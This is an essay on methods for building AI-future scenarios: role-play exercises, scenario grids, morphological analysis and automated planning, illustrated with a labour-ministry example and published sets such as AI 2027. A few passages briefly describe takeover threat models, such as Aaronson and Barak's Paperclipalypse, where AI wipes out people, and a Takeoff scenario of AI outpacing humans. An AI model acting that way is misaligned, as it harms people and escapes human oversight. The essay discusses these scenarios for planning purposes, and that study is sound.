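This is fine if readers know what they are getting. A hopeful entry can show what its author would like and what would have to go right. A reader can find the contrived steps by asking who would pay for each one, who would lose by it, and how the losers would respond.

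Kokotajlo would like more hopeful scenarios, particularly from people at AI companies who expect things to go well. He asks for at least a tenth of the detail in *AI 2027*, including how the companies make the AI safe and who decides its goals. In the interview he complained that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had just published an optimistic year-by-year account that said little about either. An author working backward from a good ending is most likely to skip a step at these two points.

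### Letting other people make the decisions

Readers can object to a step, but the author still decides what happens instead. In a role-play, the players decide. A player who represents China wants China to do well and has no interest in helping the author reach an ending.

*Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) draws on earlier research to identify when role-play is worth doing. Role-play suits situations where the outcome depends on how several parties respond to one another's decisions, nobody has a good list of their options, and many large organisations may have to work together. It is more useful when people expect large changes, because otherwise they could just extend past trends. Conflict between the parties also helps, because it pushes players to be inventive. The development of advanced AI fits this description well.

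The evidence cited for role-play's accuracy comes from Green, Graefe and Armstrong, who asked people to predict what the parties to real conflicts had decided. Experts and novices both did very badly when told to imagine themselves in the other side's position. When people took the roles and dealt with one another, their group decisions matched the real ones much more often. Thinking through several opponents' reactions at once is apparently too hard for one person, even an expert. This supports using role-play to find out how people react to each other. But researchers can only run such a test on conflicts whose outcome they know, so it doesn't show how well role-play predicts the arrival of human-level AI.

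Avin and colleagues held more than 30 events with 3 to 70 participants. In the early games, players chose their own roles, such as a president, the head of a robotics company or an advocacy group, and could try anything. A game had four to eight turns, each covering a year or two. In each turn, the players negotiated and then took private and public actions. A facilitator decided the results, sometimes using random numbers, and told everyone how the world had changed.

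Avin and colleagues also gave players a way to avoid an overly smooth story. About one action in ten should be something the player thinks has only a 10 percent chance of happening. An author writing alone could use the same rule, for instance by rolling a ten-sided die at every step and choosing an unlikely event when it lands on one.

These games could still end strangely. In one, three people played the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. By 2035, unemployment had reached 17.1 percent, but most people were content because of a universal basic income and other social services. Several sources had told the New York Times that somebody had built human-level AI, and they were between 25 and 75 percent confident that it was safe. China was preparing to found a small city on Mars. The players had made the political decisions, but the facilitator had decided how fast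 technology advanced and what the players' actions led to, so the players' involvement wouldn't do much to convince a reader who found the Martian city contrived.

The later version had more rules. Eight players filled two roles in each of the American government, the Chinese government, Alphabet and Tencent. They assigned AI researchers to projects and rolled dice to see which succeeded. A "technology tree", a chart of which inventions depend on which others, showed what they could work on. Avin and colleagues found that players usually had some idea of what an American president wants and can do, but much less of what the head of an AI laboratory does. As AI became more capable, players could also find the number of options overwhelming.

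### Intelligence Rising

This game developed into Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise intended mainly for teaching. Two teams play states and two play multinational technology companies. Each turn, a team may take two policy actions of any kind and decides which AI research to fund. Teams commit to their choices before they know what the others have chosen, and they can keep some decisions secret. The facilitator works out the results using each team's budget and its scores for military, diplomatic and cyber power. A later online version added conditions for a team to win and for everybody to lose.

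*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Most had 8 to 12 participants, though games at conferences had up to 60. At least 39 games included an expert, and in at least 10 more than half the players worked in AI development or governance. Others were played at universities, insurance companies and think tanks.

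The findings are the recollections of three facilitators. For 17 of the 43 games, the facilitator filled in an optional form afterwards, describing the main events and how prominent themes such as espionage, military threats and agreements between states had been. For the study, each facilitator reread his own forms and listed what he had learned, and the three then grouped their answers. They report that races to build advanced AI tend to destabilise the world of the game, that players often reach international agreements that prove hard to sustain, and that cybersecurity matters a great deal.

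These are sensible conclusions, but people who worry about AI races would probably have reached them without playing. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that the three facilitators, who had helped design the game and also wrote the study, pushed the story in particular directions, both openly and without meaning to. The facilitators also exchanged lessons between games, so their impressions aren't independent. So the study is better evidence of what happens in Intelligence Rising than of what would happen in the world.

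### What the organisers still choose

Role-play removes one source of contrivance, because no single person decides how everyone reacts. The organisers still choose where the game begins, what the rules allow and who plays.

The AI Futures Project's own exercise shows how much the opening can matter. It takes four hours and has 8 to 14 players. Past players have included researchers from leading AI companies, congressional staff and journalists. The game starts in April 2027 of the *AI 2027* story, when an American company has just built an AI that programs better than any human and China has stolen a copy. The AI Futures Project reports that most games end with superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. It also reports that cyberattacks happen in every game, China sometimes invades Taiwan, and a few games include a third world war.

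The games don't show that superintelligence is likely, because the players start with most of the necessary technology and a rival close behind, and nobody can play a world in which progress stalled in 2026. The organisers start in April 2027 because they consider it the last point in their story that comes anywhere close to a robust prediction, and they expect governments to consider extreme measures after it. That is a good reason to want other people's decisions from then on, but a player who doubts the opening can't act on that doubt. The games also influenced the scenario whose events they start from, so agreement between the two is weak evidence for either.

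The game's rules have a similar effect. If a technology tree leads to extremely powerful AI, teams that keep funding research will tend to reach it. If an action takes few resources and often works, players will use it in every game, so the cyberattacks may partly reflect how easy the game makes them. Players also have no company to lose or voters to face, so they may take risks that a real president would avoid.

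The choice of players also matters. All five conference games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe took place at meetings of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to be well aware of AI risks. Most of the other groups heard about the game by word of mouth, and about half the games were in Britain. Players who already worry about AI races may start or prevent one because they expect it.

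Organisers can test how much these choices matter by changing one at a time. They can run the same opening with civil servants and then with engineers, or give the same players an opening in which AI has progressed more slowly. Military wargames sometimes have a separate group of judges, called a white cell, decide the results of players' actions, so that players don't suspect the facilitator of steering the game. Avin and colleagues ended their games with a discussion in which players could record any result they disagreed with. A pattern that holds up across these changes and objections deserves more attention than one that appears only when a particular person runs the game.

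Even a small role-play could improve the ministry story. Suppose the author invites five people for an afternoon to play the minister, the official, the union, the AI supplier and a lawyer for the claimants. In the second turn, the lawyer announces that her clients have AI too, and that everyone whose claim the ministry refused has filed a well-written appeal overnight. The courts can't cope, and the minister has to choose between hiring people to read the files and letting AI answer the appeals. This problem bears directly on the claim that officials approve decisions they can't check, but the author hadn't thought of it. It came up only because the role-play included someone to represent the claimants.

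## Building several scenarios from one list of assumptions

An afternoon of role-play gives the minister and the lawyers in the ministry story better reasons for what they do, but it still produces only one story. A reader who expects AI to stay expensive can stop reading as soon as the price comes up. If there are three stories, and in one of them AI costs too much to use on ordinary claims, she can keep reading without believing any of them, as long as she accepts that each could happen and that nobody knows which will.

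Adding stories doesn't help much if each one is a single detailed history. For example, if each of five stories has a 1 percent chance of happening exactly as told, the chance that any of them will is at most 5 percent. A set of stories works better when each one represents a large group of similar futures, because a few groups can cover nearly everything the author thinks possible. Scenario planners have developed several ways to form such groups.

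### From RAND to Shell

Herman Kahn began writing scenarios for military planners at RAND. He and Anthony Wiener later defined a scenario as a hypothetical sequence of events meant to draw attention to causes and decision points. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) cites this definition and recounts how the oil company Shell made the method famous. In the early 1970s, Shell's planners prepared a range of futures. In some, the oil-producing countries restricted supply, and in another, growth continued without a crisis. When the embargo came in 1973, Shell's leaders had already worked through a disruption of that kind.

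Pierre Wack, one of those planners, described the work in "Scenarios: Uncharted Waters Ahead" (1985) and argued that scenarios must change how managers see the world. A manager who reads four possible oil prices but still plans for the one she always expected has gained nothing from the other three. The success at Shell helps explain why planners usually write scenarios in sets, though one success doesn't prove that scenarios improve decisions.

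### Two uncertainties, four scenarios

In a common version of the method, planners combine two uncertainties:

1. They decide what question the scenarios should help answer, and for what year.
2. They list the things outside the reader's control that could change the answer.
3. They pick the two that matter most and are hardest to predict.
4. They choose two opposite values for each, which gives a grid with four cells.
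5. For each cell, they write a history that leads there from the present, and give it a short name.

The think tank behind Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* sorts its scenarios by two such uncertainties. One is whether AI speeds up its own development or progress is gradual. The other is whether a single actor or several competitors develop the most advanced AI. Applied to the labour ministry, they might give this grid:

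| | One developer is far ahead | Several developers compete |
|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | The ministry rents the only AI that can do the work and has nothing to check it against. | One AI can check another, but both change every few weeks. |
| Gradual progress | The supplier raises its price every year, so clerks keep many of the cases. | The ministry runs a modest AI of its own, and clerks have had years to learn its mistakes. |

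An official who approves thousands of decisions she can't check fits easily into both cells in the top row but hardly at all into the bottom-right cell, so the central claim probably depends more on the speed of progress than on the number of developers.

The grid is quick to make and easy to remember, but it can't include the price of AI or the law on signatures. Its uncertainties may also be related. If a company's AI speeds up the company's own research, that company may get far ahead of its rivals, so the author has to explain why several developers are still competing in the top right cell. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) place all five of the Centre's scenarios on these two axes in *Advanced AI*, which contains the scenarios' full text, but warn that the axes are not precisely defined. They had built the scenarios from a longer list and used the grid mainly to help readers navigate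 them.

Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies strategy for AI risk, recommends scenario planning because neither AI experts nor practised forecasters have predicted AI reliably. It describes sets of scenarios of different sizes. The economist Anton Korinek built three scenarios from one uncertainty: business as usual, human-level AI in about twenty years, and human-level AI in about five. Anthropic also built three from one uncertainty, the difficulty of making AI safe: optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic. Combining the two uncertainties gives nine scenarios.

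Combining assumptions in a grid can show how they affect each other. Someone who considers only dates may prefer human-level AI to arrive in twenty years rather than five. But if safety turns out to be easy, the same person may want the benefits sooner.

Convergence Analysis estimates that people can reason through every combination of at most four to six uncertainties. Hua and Belfield, who studied European competition law under different AI futures, had 486 combinations and considered their uncertainties mostly one at a time, which left out the combined effects. Kilian and colleagues listed 14 uncertainties, with more than 15 million combinations, and needed a computer to work through them.

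### Checking pairs instead of whole stories

Morphological analysis makes longer lists manageable. The author lists the main uncertainties, gives each a few possible values, and removes every combination that contains two values that can't go together. For the ministry in 2035, the list might be:

| Uncertainty | Possible values |
|---|---|
| What AI can do | Draft letters for clerks / assess ordinary claims / assess any claim |
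| Who can supply it | Anyone, on an ordinary computer / several companies / one company |
| Price of AI that does an hour of a clerk's work | 25 cents / $5 / $50 |
| What the law requires | Nothing, so the AI may decide / a person signs each decision / a person reads each file |

Four uncertainties with three values each give 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 combinations. The author judges pairs of values instead of judging all 81 worlds. Four uncertainties can be paired in six ways, and each pairing gives nine pairs of values, so there are 54 pairs to check. The reduction is greater for longer lists. Ten uncertainties with three values each have 59,049 combinations but only 405 pairs.

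An AI that anyone can run on an ordinary computer can't cost $50 an hour. Ruling out this pair removes nine combinations, because the other two uncertainties can each still take any of three values. The author might also decide that parliament wouldn't let an AI decide claims if it can only draft letters, and that a company without competitors wouldn't charge as little as 25 cents. Together, the three exclusions remove 25 combinations rather than 27, because two combinations each contain two of the excluded pairs.

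That leaves 56, which is far too many stories to write. The author groups them by what matters to the central claim, in this case what the official does all day:

| Scenario | Number of combinations | What puts a combination in this group |
|---|---|---|
| The AI decides | 10 | The law requires nobody, and AI can assess claims for $5 an hour or less |
| The official signs unread batches | 10 | The law requires only a signature, and AI can assess claims for $5 an hour or less |
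| Clerks still decide | 36 | AI can only draft letters, or costs more than a clerk, or the law requires someone to read each file |

The author then picks one combination from each group and writes its history forward from today. The supplier's identity doesn't distinguish any of the groups, so it can be an illustrative detail, although it matters indirectly through the price.

The counts are not probabilities. The official signs unread batches in 10 of the 56 combinations, but this doesn't mean there is an 18 percent chance she will, because some combinations are much more likely than others. The author could also change the fraction just by adding a price of $10 to the list.

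### What the pair checks miss

Few of the 54 judgements are as clear as the one about the ordinary computer. Another analyst might keep the pair of one supplier and a price of 25 cents, because the single supplier could be a government that gives its AI away. She would then have 64 combinations left instead of 56. Neither analyst has made a mistake, and a reader who sees only the finished scenarios won't know that they disagreed.

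Analysts are also likely to remove futures that are strange but possible, such as one in which a government lets a program decide claims that the program can't assess properly. Australia's government made this mistake for several years in the 2010s, when it demanded repayments from welfare recipients based on a crude automated calculation. A ministry that planned only for the 56 remaining combinations would have no plan for it.

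Checking can't restore a value that the author left off the list. *Definitions for Conditions*, a list of 15 uncertainties about advanced AI with three or four values each, shows how easily this happens. Under takeoff speed, it gives one slow value and two moderate ones, but no fast one. A fast takeoff appears only in the definition of the highest level of capability, so combining that level with a slow takeoff would contradict the list's own definitions. AI that arrives in 2037 also fits two of the list's date values, one for arrival before 2040 and one for 2035 to 2070.

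In a related method, cross-impact balance, the analyst scores how strongly each value encourages or discourages the others. Suppose AI can assess any claim for 25 cents an hour, several companies supply it, and the law requires a person to read each file. No pair of these values is impossible, so morphological analysis keeps the combination. In cross-impact balance, the analyst might score the effect of cheap AI on the reading rule at −2, because the rule now wastes a lot of money, and its effect on a law that requires only a signature at +2. AI's ability to assess any claim might add −1 and +1, and the number of suppliers might add nothing. The reading rule then totals −3 and the signature law +3, so the analyst discards the combination as unstable. This catches tensions that a yes-or-no test misses, but an unstable law can still last for years. As Abdelwahed and colleagues note, both methods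 describe the final situation but leave out the events that lead to it.

### From 512 combinations to ten endings

The Centre for Future Generations has published an unusually full account of how it built its scenarios between August 2024 and April 2025. Its researchers began with 25 uncertainties that could change major decisions about AI. To keep the list short and its items fairly independent, they removed those that were mainly causes or effects of others. They dropped job losses, for example, because these depend largely on how well AI can work by itself. Leaving out job losses may suit a study of international AI policy, but an author writing about a labour ministry would probably keep them.

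Nine yes-or-no uncertainties remained. They include whether AI can at least triple the speed of AI research, whether a reliable method exists for giving very capable AI its developer's goals, and whether at least twenty countries and regions, including the US, the EU and China, agree on binding limits. Together they have 512 possible sets of answers. The researchers judged pairs and triplets of answers, removed those they considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten stories.

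The published account gives four rules for removing combinations. If each rule strikes out only the answers printed beside it, 210 of the 512 combinations remain. So the researchers got down to ten mainly by grouping combinations, based on what they thought policymakers needed to read about.

A single rule can remove important futures. One rule removes those that combine a clear front-runner, a narrow American lead over China and no international agreement. The Centre defines a front-runner as a developer at least a year ahead of its competitors, and a narrow lead as less than a year. An American company therefore can't be the front-runner if the American lead over China is narrow. But if a Chinese developer were two years ahead, there would be a clear front-runner, and the American lead would, read literally, be less than a year. The rule therefore removes a future in which China is far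 ahead and there is no international agreement, which many policymakers would want to consider. The explanation printed beside the rule adds to the confusion by describing the narrow lead as at least a year.

Another rule concerns powerful models that anyone can download. The researchers excluded futures in which such models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale. They say they did this because misuse matters more to policymakers, not because futures without it are unlikely. But the answers printed beside the rule describe the opposite case, in which safeguards against misuse fail, so anyone who reused the rule as printed would exclude the futures the researchers wanted to keep.

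The researchers wrote the stories year by year, and some share a beginning until one event makes them diverge. They then consulted 20 experts from universities, civil society and government, deliberately leaving out people who worked in the AI industry. The researchers had assumed that an arms race between the United States and China would end in war, but some experts suggested a long stand-off instead, and the published scenario has both endings. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of *AI 2027* were among the experts, so any resemblance between the two projects is weak evidence that either is right.

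The result was five scenarios with two endings each, and no probabilities:

- **Plateau:** Progress stalls, and AI settles into useful but narrow work.
- **Big AI:** A few companies sell capable AI agents and become very powerful.
- **Diplomacy:** A serious AI incident slows development, and governments try to control it together.
- **Arms Race:** The United States and China build AI in state-backed projects.
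- **Takeoff:** AI speeds up its own development until it is far more capable than people.

Because the stories have dates, readers can already check some of their early steps. In Plateau, investors lose interest during 2026, and by the end of the year companies can't pay for ever-larger models. Financial Express' *AI and 2030* describes companies investing heavily in computing power, and cites a report that OpenAI expects, between 2026 and 2030, to spend about $278 billion more than it takes in. Progress may still stall later, but Plateau's dates look wrong. A reader who had only this story might now dismiss the whole exercise, but the set includes four others.

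### The British scenarios and the missing government

The British government's science office wrote its first set of AI scenarios quickly, in time for an international summit on AI safety in November 2023, and published them much later as GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025). More than 70 experts contributed to the scenarios and an accompanying paper on risks. The authors used five uncertainties and scored each scenario from 1 (low) to 5 (high) on all of them:

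| Uncertainty | Unpredictable Advanced AI | AI Disrupts the Workforce | AI "Wild West" | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | AI Disappoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Access | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Safety | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Use | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Global cooperation | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

A grid of capability and access would put AI Disrupts the Workforce and Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge in the same corner, although they describe quite different worlds. In the first, technology companies control capable but specialised systems, and the public turns against automation. In the second, very general systems spread through the economy, and one may be so capable that nobody can test everything it does. The additional uncertainties help to distinguish the two scenarios.

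In the last row, no scenario scores above 3 for global cooperation, so none shows what very capable AI would be like in a cooperative world. GO-Science finds that governments have more trouble managing problems when their measures aren't global. This is probably true, but GO-Science had already assumed weak cooperation in every scenario that has capable AI.

The most debatable choice was to write all five scenarios "policy off", leaving out any new policy that the British government might introduce. This makes a policy easier to test. Officials who want to know whether licences for powerful AI would prevent harm can add them to each of the five worlds and ask what would change. If the scenarios already included licences, officials would see only the harm that remained and couldn't tell how much the licences had prevented.

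But it is hard to believe that a government would do nothing while AI causes one crisis after another. GO-Science calls it "implausible to imagine" that the government would take no action before 2030. Inaction is least believable in the scenarios where AI does the most harm, and officials most need to take those scenarios seriously.

The choice also affected the tone of the scenarios. Since most of the experts thought that AI would need government action to turn out well, GO-Science deliberately included no largely favourable scenario. It then discussed the five scenarios with members of the public and reported that they found risks easier to imagine than opportunities. They may well have felt that way already, but discussing five scenarios full of problems may also have influenced their answers.

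The Centre for Future Generations lets governments react. In its story of hackers using unrestricted AI, the United States, the European Union and China hastily ban the publication of large models, and the EU turns its cybersecurity agency into a kind of police force. These reactions make the story more believable, but an official who wants to test an earlier ban would have to rewrite everything that follows from the ban.

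Which choice is better depends on who will use the scenarios. Convergence Analysis observes that one actor may be able to change something another has to accept. The ministry can't set the price of AI, but the minister can propose a law on signatures. A set written for her should leave the law out of the uncertainties and let her try each version of it in every world. A set written for the company that sells the AI should treat the law as uncertain and the price as a decision. In either case, the author can write the expected reaction as a separate second version, so that readers don't take an assumption made for testing as a prediction that nobody will react.

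GO-Science updated the scenarios in June 2026 because AI capabilities, investment and adoption had increased significantly since 2023 and geopolitics had changed dramatically. It reported that people across government had used the first set widely. The new set also has five scenarios, which range from slow progress, with less disruption than expected, to progress that takes off, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026). In one, the economy booms while people remain involved in most tasks, and in another, rapid progress displaces many workers. GO-Science had to replace its scenarios for 2030 after less than three years, which suggests that AI scenarios go out of date quickly even when they cover several possibilities.

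### Five worlds from a few questions

The computer scientists Aaronson and Barak used a much simpler method in *Five Worlds of AI*. They borrowed the idea from Russell Impagliazzo, who in 1995 described five worlds that differ in which mathematical problems are hard for computers. Aaronson and Barak chose extreme cases, gave no probabilities and didn't try to cover every possibility.

Three yes-or-no questions sort their worlds. The first is whether progress in AI stalls fairly soon. If it does, the result is AI-Fizzle. If it doesn't, the second question is whether civilisation continues in a recognisable form, and the third is whether the outcome is good for people. If civilisation does continue, AI remains a tool and brings a revolution comparable to the industrial one, which is mostly good in Futurama and mostly bad in AI-Dystopia. If it doesn't, AI becomes something like a new species,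 which looks after people in Singularia and wipes them out in Paperclipalypse. There are five worlds rather than eight because the second and third questions are unnecessary if AI fizzles.

The worlds differ in what they imply for regulation. In Futurama, rules would mainly keep power from concentrating in a few companies or governments. In Singularia, they would be unnecessary, and in Paperclipalypse, ordinary rules would only delay the catastrophe by a few years. Aaronson and Barak suggest that this may be a reason to focus on the worlds people can do more about, however likely Paperclipalypse is. That is reasonable for someone drafting ordinary regulation, but it would be a bad reason for everyone to stop thinking about the worst case, especially since Aaronson and Barak mention that a worldwide ban enforced by armies might prevent it.

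The names of the good and bad worlds make them sound more distinct than they are. Futurama and AI-Dystopia rest on similar technical assumptions, and Aaronson and Barak admit that two people could give the same future different names. When the physicist John Preskill asked where the world of cyborgs was, Aaronson replied that it could belong to Singularia, AI-Dystopia or Futurama, depending on whether one considers life as a cyborg heaven, hell or neither. Another reader noted the lack of a world like Hanson's, in which everything changes quickly and people disagree about whether the change was good. An author can avoid this problem by naming each scenario after what happens in it and letting readers decide whether they like it.

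Aaronson and Barak's sketch of Paperclipalypse was only a few paragraphs long, but people still ended up arguing about an example in it. The sketch described the usual picture as an AI with one strong and oddly specific goal, such as making paperclips. Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that an AI with a thousand different desires would be just as dangerous if none of them included human happiness. Barak replied that they had offered the single goal only as the usual picture, and that an AI with a thousand strong goals would be much the same.

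### Letting a program search for the stories

All these sets depend on what a few people thought of in the time they had. A language model can draft scenarios much faster, but Abdelwahed and colleagues note that such stories read smoothly and often contradict themselves. Their program, Polyscene, uses automated planning instead of a language model. Automated planning is a branch of AI in which a program searches for sequences of actions that follow given rules.

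The analyst first lists the kinds of events that can occur, with what must be true before each one and what it changes. An embargo, for example, requires the oil producers to be united. The analyst also states what each actor wants, which outcomes distinguish one scenario from another, and how many events a story may contain. Polyscene then returns one story for each distinct outcome it can reach.

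The program counts an actor's action as plausible only if it serves the actor's aims, responds to something done to the actor, or prepares for a later action that does one of these. This test is useful for any scenario because it catches a government that acts only when the plot needs it to. The program also rejects any accident or other outside event that nobody later acts on. Real life is full of such events, and a story without them may sound contrived, so an author might want to put a few back.

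Abdelwahed and colleagues tried Polyscene on wars among six countries, starting from the situation on 1 January 2021. Six countries form 15 pairs, so there are 32,768 possible combinations of wars. With at most five events per story, Polyscene found eight outcomes, which involved wars between five of the pairs. Three of those five pairs fought within the next five years (Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States), and none of the other ten pairs did.

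These results look impressive, but the developers chose the countries and wrote the rules after the wars had happened. They present the comparison as an illustration rather than a test. A story could also reach a correct outcome by an odd route. In the one that ends with Russia attacking Ukraine, Ukraine first asks Iran for support against Russia. A reader in 2021 might well have rejected the story because of Iran and missed the warning about the war.

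Nobody has yet used Polyscene for a story about human-level AI, and doing so would be harder than using it for wars. For the wars, its developers took 65 kinds of event from a standard list of what states do to one another. For a second trial, on shipping, they had no such list, so they compiled 17 kinds of event from several sources. They left out moving cargo across Panama by rail, which the shipping company Maersk did when drought restricted the canal in 2024, so no story could include it. There is also no standard list of what people and companies do once AI can do any office job. In the ministry story, the program could produce the night when thousands of claimants file AI-written appeals only if someone had already thought to add such appeals to the list.

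## Telling readers what is claimed and what is illustration

A finished scenario doesn't show the assumptions behind it, the combinations its author rejected or the objections that changed the draft. The date of an event may be a careful estimate and the name of the president little better than a random pick, but both are stated as fact in the story, and readers have to guess which is which. An author can tell them, but each way of doing so has a drawback.

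### A contrived paragraph and a better one

A careless author might write the labour ministry scene like this:

> At 9:02 on the morning of 14 March 2035, Clara Voss pressed a key and approved 40,000 decisions she would never read. Google, the last AI company on Earth, had written them all overnight. Three weeks earlier, hackers had wiped the ministry's archive. The next day the leader of the clerks' union had fallen ill, and that Friday parliament had passed the Human Signature Act without debate. The minister, who had always despised clerks, had then dismissed all 600 of them, and nobody would ever check a claim again.

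All of these events are possible, but they sound contrived because each one removes an obstacle to the ending. The hackers make checking impossible, the illness prevents a strike, and the law explains why Voss is there. The minister's only motive is dislike, which isn't enough to explain what he does.

A second version starts with a note outside the story and ends with another:

> *Where AI assesses benefit claims for far less than a clerk costs, and the law asks only for a human signature, officials will approve decisions they have no practical way of checking. The author thinks this somewhat more likely than not. The chance that it happens in the way told here is well under 1 percent.*
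>
> About five years after AI became able to do any office job, an official at a labour ministry approves 40,000 decisions on unemployment benefit. She has read twelve. Reading them all would take her two working years, and the next batch arrives tomorrow. The ministry once had several hundred clerks for this work. As they left, the finance ministry refused to pay for new ones, since claimants were getting their answers faster than before. The clerks' union went on strike, and the minister ended the strike by promising that a person would sign every decision. He didn't promise that the person would read it.
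>
> The strike could have ended differently. The union might have demanded that nobody sign more than 80 decisions a day, about as many as one person can read. The ministry would then have needed 500 people for today's batch, and the story would stop here.
>
> *The claim depends on the price of AI and on the signature law. Any batch much larger than 80 would do as well as 40,000. The country and the supplier don't matter, so the author has left them out. Australia's automated demands for welfare repayments are a precedent.*

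### What the changes gain and cost

The opening note helps readers see which objections count. Doubting that AI will be cheap is a serious objection to the claim, whereas doubting that the clerks would strike is an objection only to the story. Giving separate probabilities for the claim and the story also shows how much their likelihoods differ. But the note gives away the ending, and the probability for the claim rests on little evidence. Readers may also repeat that probability without its conditions. A phrase such as "somewhat more likely than not" implies less precision than "56 percent", but nobody can score its accuracy as exactly.

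The closing note marks which details matter. *AI 2027* could include a similar note in the margin beside its 2028 election, which J. D. Vance wins. In *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, Kokotajlo said that he wasn't confident Vance would even run, and that people shouldn't read much into the result. A note would reach readers who never hear the interview. Authors should write such notes before publication, because it is tempting to call a detail illustrative once a critic has shown that it is wrong.

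Leaving out the country and the supplier gives readers fewer things to dispute. It also makes the scene harder to picture, and Danish and American readers will probably imagine quite different ministries. An author can leave out only details that the claim doesn't depend on. If the note had left out the price of AI, a reader could fairly suspect that the author was hiding a problem.

The paragraph about the strike shows that the author doesn't consider the outcome inevitable, and it points to something a union could do to change it. But a single branch can suggest that there are only two possible futures and that everything before the branch is certain. *AI 2027* has this problem because it branches only in autumn 2027, more than two years into the story. Kokotajlo thinks a whole tree of scenarios would dispel the illusion of certainty, and he said in the interview that his team was working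 on two more branches that split off earlier.

In the second version, everyone has an ordinary motive. The finance ministry wants to save money, the union wants to protect jobs and the minister wants the strike to end. None of them wants an official to sign decisions she hasn't read. These motives make the story less contrived, but experiments suggest that a fitting motive also leads people to overestimate how likely an event is. An author who supplies good motives therefore has more reason to state how improbable the whole story is. The Australian precedent has a similar drawback. It shows that a government can make this kind of mistake, but the author picked it because it fits, so readers can learn little from it about how often governments do so.

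### A title that looks like a date

The contrived version gives the time to the minute, while the better one gives only "about five years after AI became able to do any office job". That keeps the detail that matters to the claim, which is how long the ministry had to adapt. The disadvantage is that nobody can prove the author wrong until five years after AI reaches that level.

*AI 2027* gives exact dates and has a year in its title. Some readers evidently took 2027 as a firm date for human-level AI. On 22 November 2025 the AI Futures Project added a note to the introduction "to prevent misunderstandings", saying that they don't know when such AI will arrive. When they published the scenario, 2027 was their most likely single year, and their median dates were somewhat later.

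The most likely year and the median can be several years apart. Suppose a forecaster gives these probabilities, which are invented:

| Year in which human-level AI arrives | Probability | Probability that it has arrived by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5% | 5% |
| 2027 | 15% | 20% |
| 2028 | 12% | 32% |
| 2029 | 10% | 42% |
| 2030 | 9% | 51% |
| Later or never | 49% | |

This forecaster considers no other year more likely than 2027, so it is a reasonable year to set a story. But she also thinks there is an 80 percent chance that human-level AI won't arrive by the end of 2027, and her median is 2030. AI forecasts are often skewed this way because AI can't arrive much sooner than now but could arrive much later. An author who always sets the story in the most likely year will therefore tend to choose a date that is too early.

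The scenario also includes a warning about its pace. During 2027, the AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at all tasks, but the authors think this could plausibly happen up to about five times faster or slower. At the slowest speed, it would take until the end of 2031. Many people will see only the title, which leaves out this uncertainty.

Kokotajlo told his interviewer, Jasmine Sun, that some people thought the team was more confident than it was, though most seemed not to. Sun wished the website had a live display of each new piece of evidence that changed the authors' minds. The dates in the story stay the same while the authors' forecasts change, and a live display would keep readers up to date in a way that a single note can't.

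### A memo from 2028

Citrini Research's *THE 2028 GLOBAL INTELLIGENCE CRISIS* (2026) is a scenario written as an investment research firm's memo dated 30 June 2028. In the story, companies replace office workers with AI and spend the savings on more AI. The displaced workers buy less, so companies that sell to consumers come under pressure and cut more staff. By June 2028, American unemployment is 10.2 percent and the S&P 500 share index has fallen 38 percent from its peak in October 2026.

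Citrini published the memo on Sunday, 22 February 2026, and introduced it as "a scenario, not a prediction". In the closing lines, it reminded readers that it was still February 2026, that the downward spiral had not begun, and that some of the events would certainly not happen. It gave no probability in either place.

On Monday the Dow fell 1.7 percent, the S&P 500 1 percent and the Nasdaq 1.1 percent. The market commentator James DePorre (2026), in *'Global Intelligence Crisis' Takes the Market Down*, called the memo the primary reason for the selling. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested only that this might be the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction".

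Other news may have frightened investors too. City AM's *Citrini Research report rattles markets as AI fears deepen tech sell-off* mentions new American tariffs and a tool Anthropic announced the same day for COBOL, an old programming language that banks still use. According to Newsmax's *'AI Doomsday' Report Sparks Job Loss Fears* (2026), which relays the Wall Street Journal, shares in the delivery company DoorDash fell 6.6 percent. The memo calls DoorDash "the poster child" for businesses that AI agents would ruin. American Express, KKR and Blackstone, which the memo also mentions, fell too. But so did four companies it doesn't mention. Datadog, CrowdStrike and Zscaler each fell more than 9 percent, and IBM fell 13 percent, which City AM links to the COBOL tool. The memo probably contributed to the selling, but these figures don't show how much.

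Press coverage sometimes presented the Citrini scenario as a forecast, despite its disclaimer. Invezz's *Citrini research* (2026) states in its headline that the S&P 500 is "to drop 38% from 2026 highs by June 2028". In *‘Ghost GDP,’ a white-collar recession, and the death of friction* (Fortune, 2026), Nick Lichtenberg calls the scenario fictional and hypothetical, but also writes "Citrini forecasts" and "Citrini predicted". People repeat a striking number more readily than the warning that came with it. The decimal in "10.2 percent" makes this worse, because it makes the figure look like a measurement. "About one worker in ten" would have served the story equally well.

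The memo also contains made-up news headlines with future dates, credited to Bloomberg, the Financial Times and Reuters. Someone who sees one in a screenshot can tell only from the date that it is fiction. Kevin Warsh appears as chair of the Federal Reserve and describes the economy in words invented for the memo.

Real names do let readers check an example. The memo describes a $5 billion loan to the software company Zendesk in 2022, made on the assumption that its customers would keep renewing their subscriptions. Readers can look up the loan and judge for themselves whether AI threatens it. The AI Futures Project instead invented OpenBrain, the leading AI company in its story, to avoid singling out a real one, though at least one reader still saw a thinly veiled jab at Sam Altman of OpenAI. Authors who want both advantages could use real names for things that have already happened and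 invented ones for everything after that.

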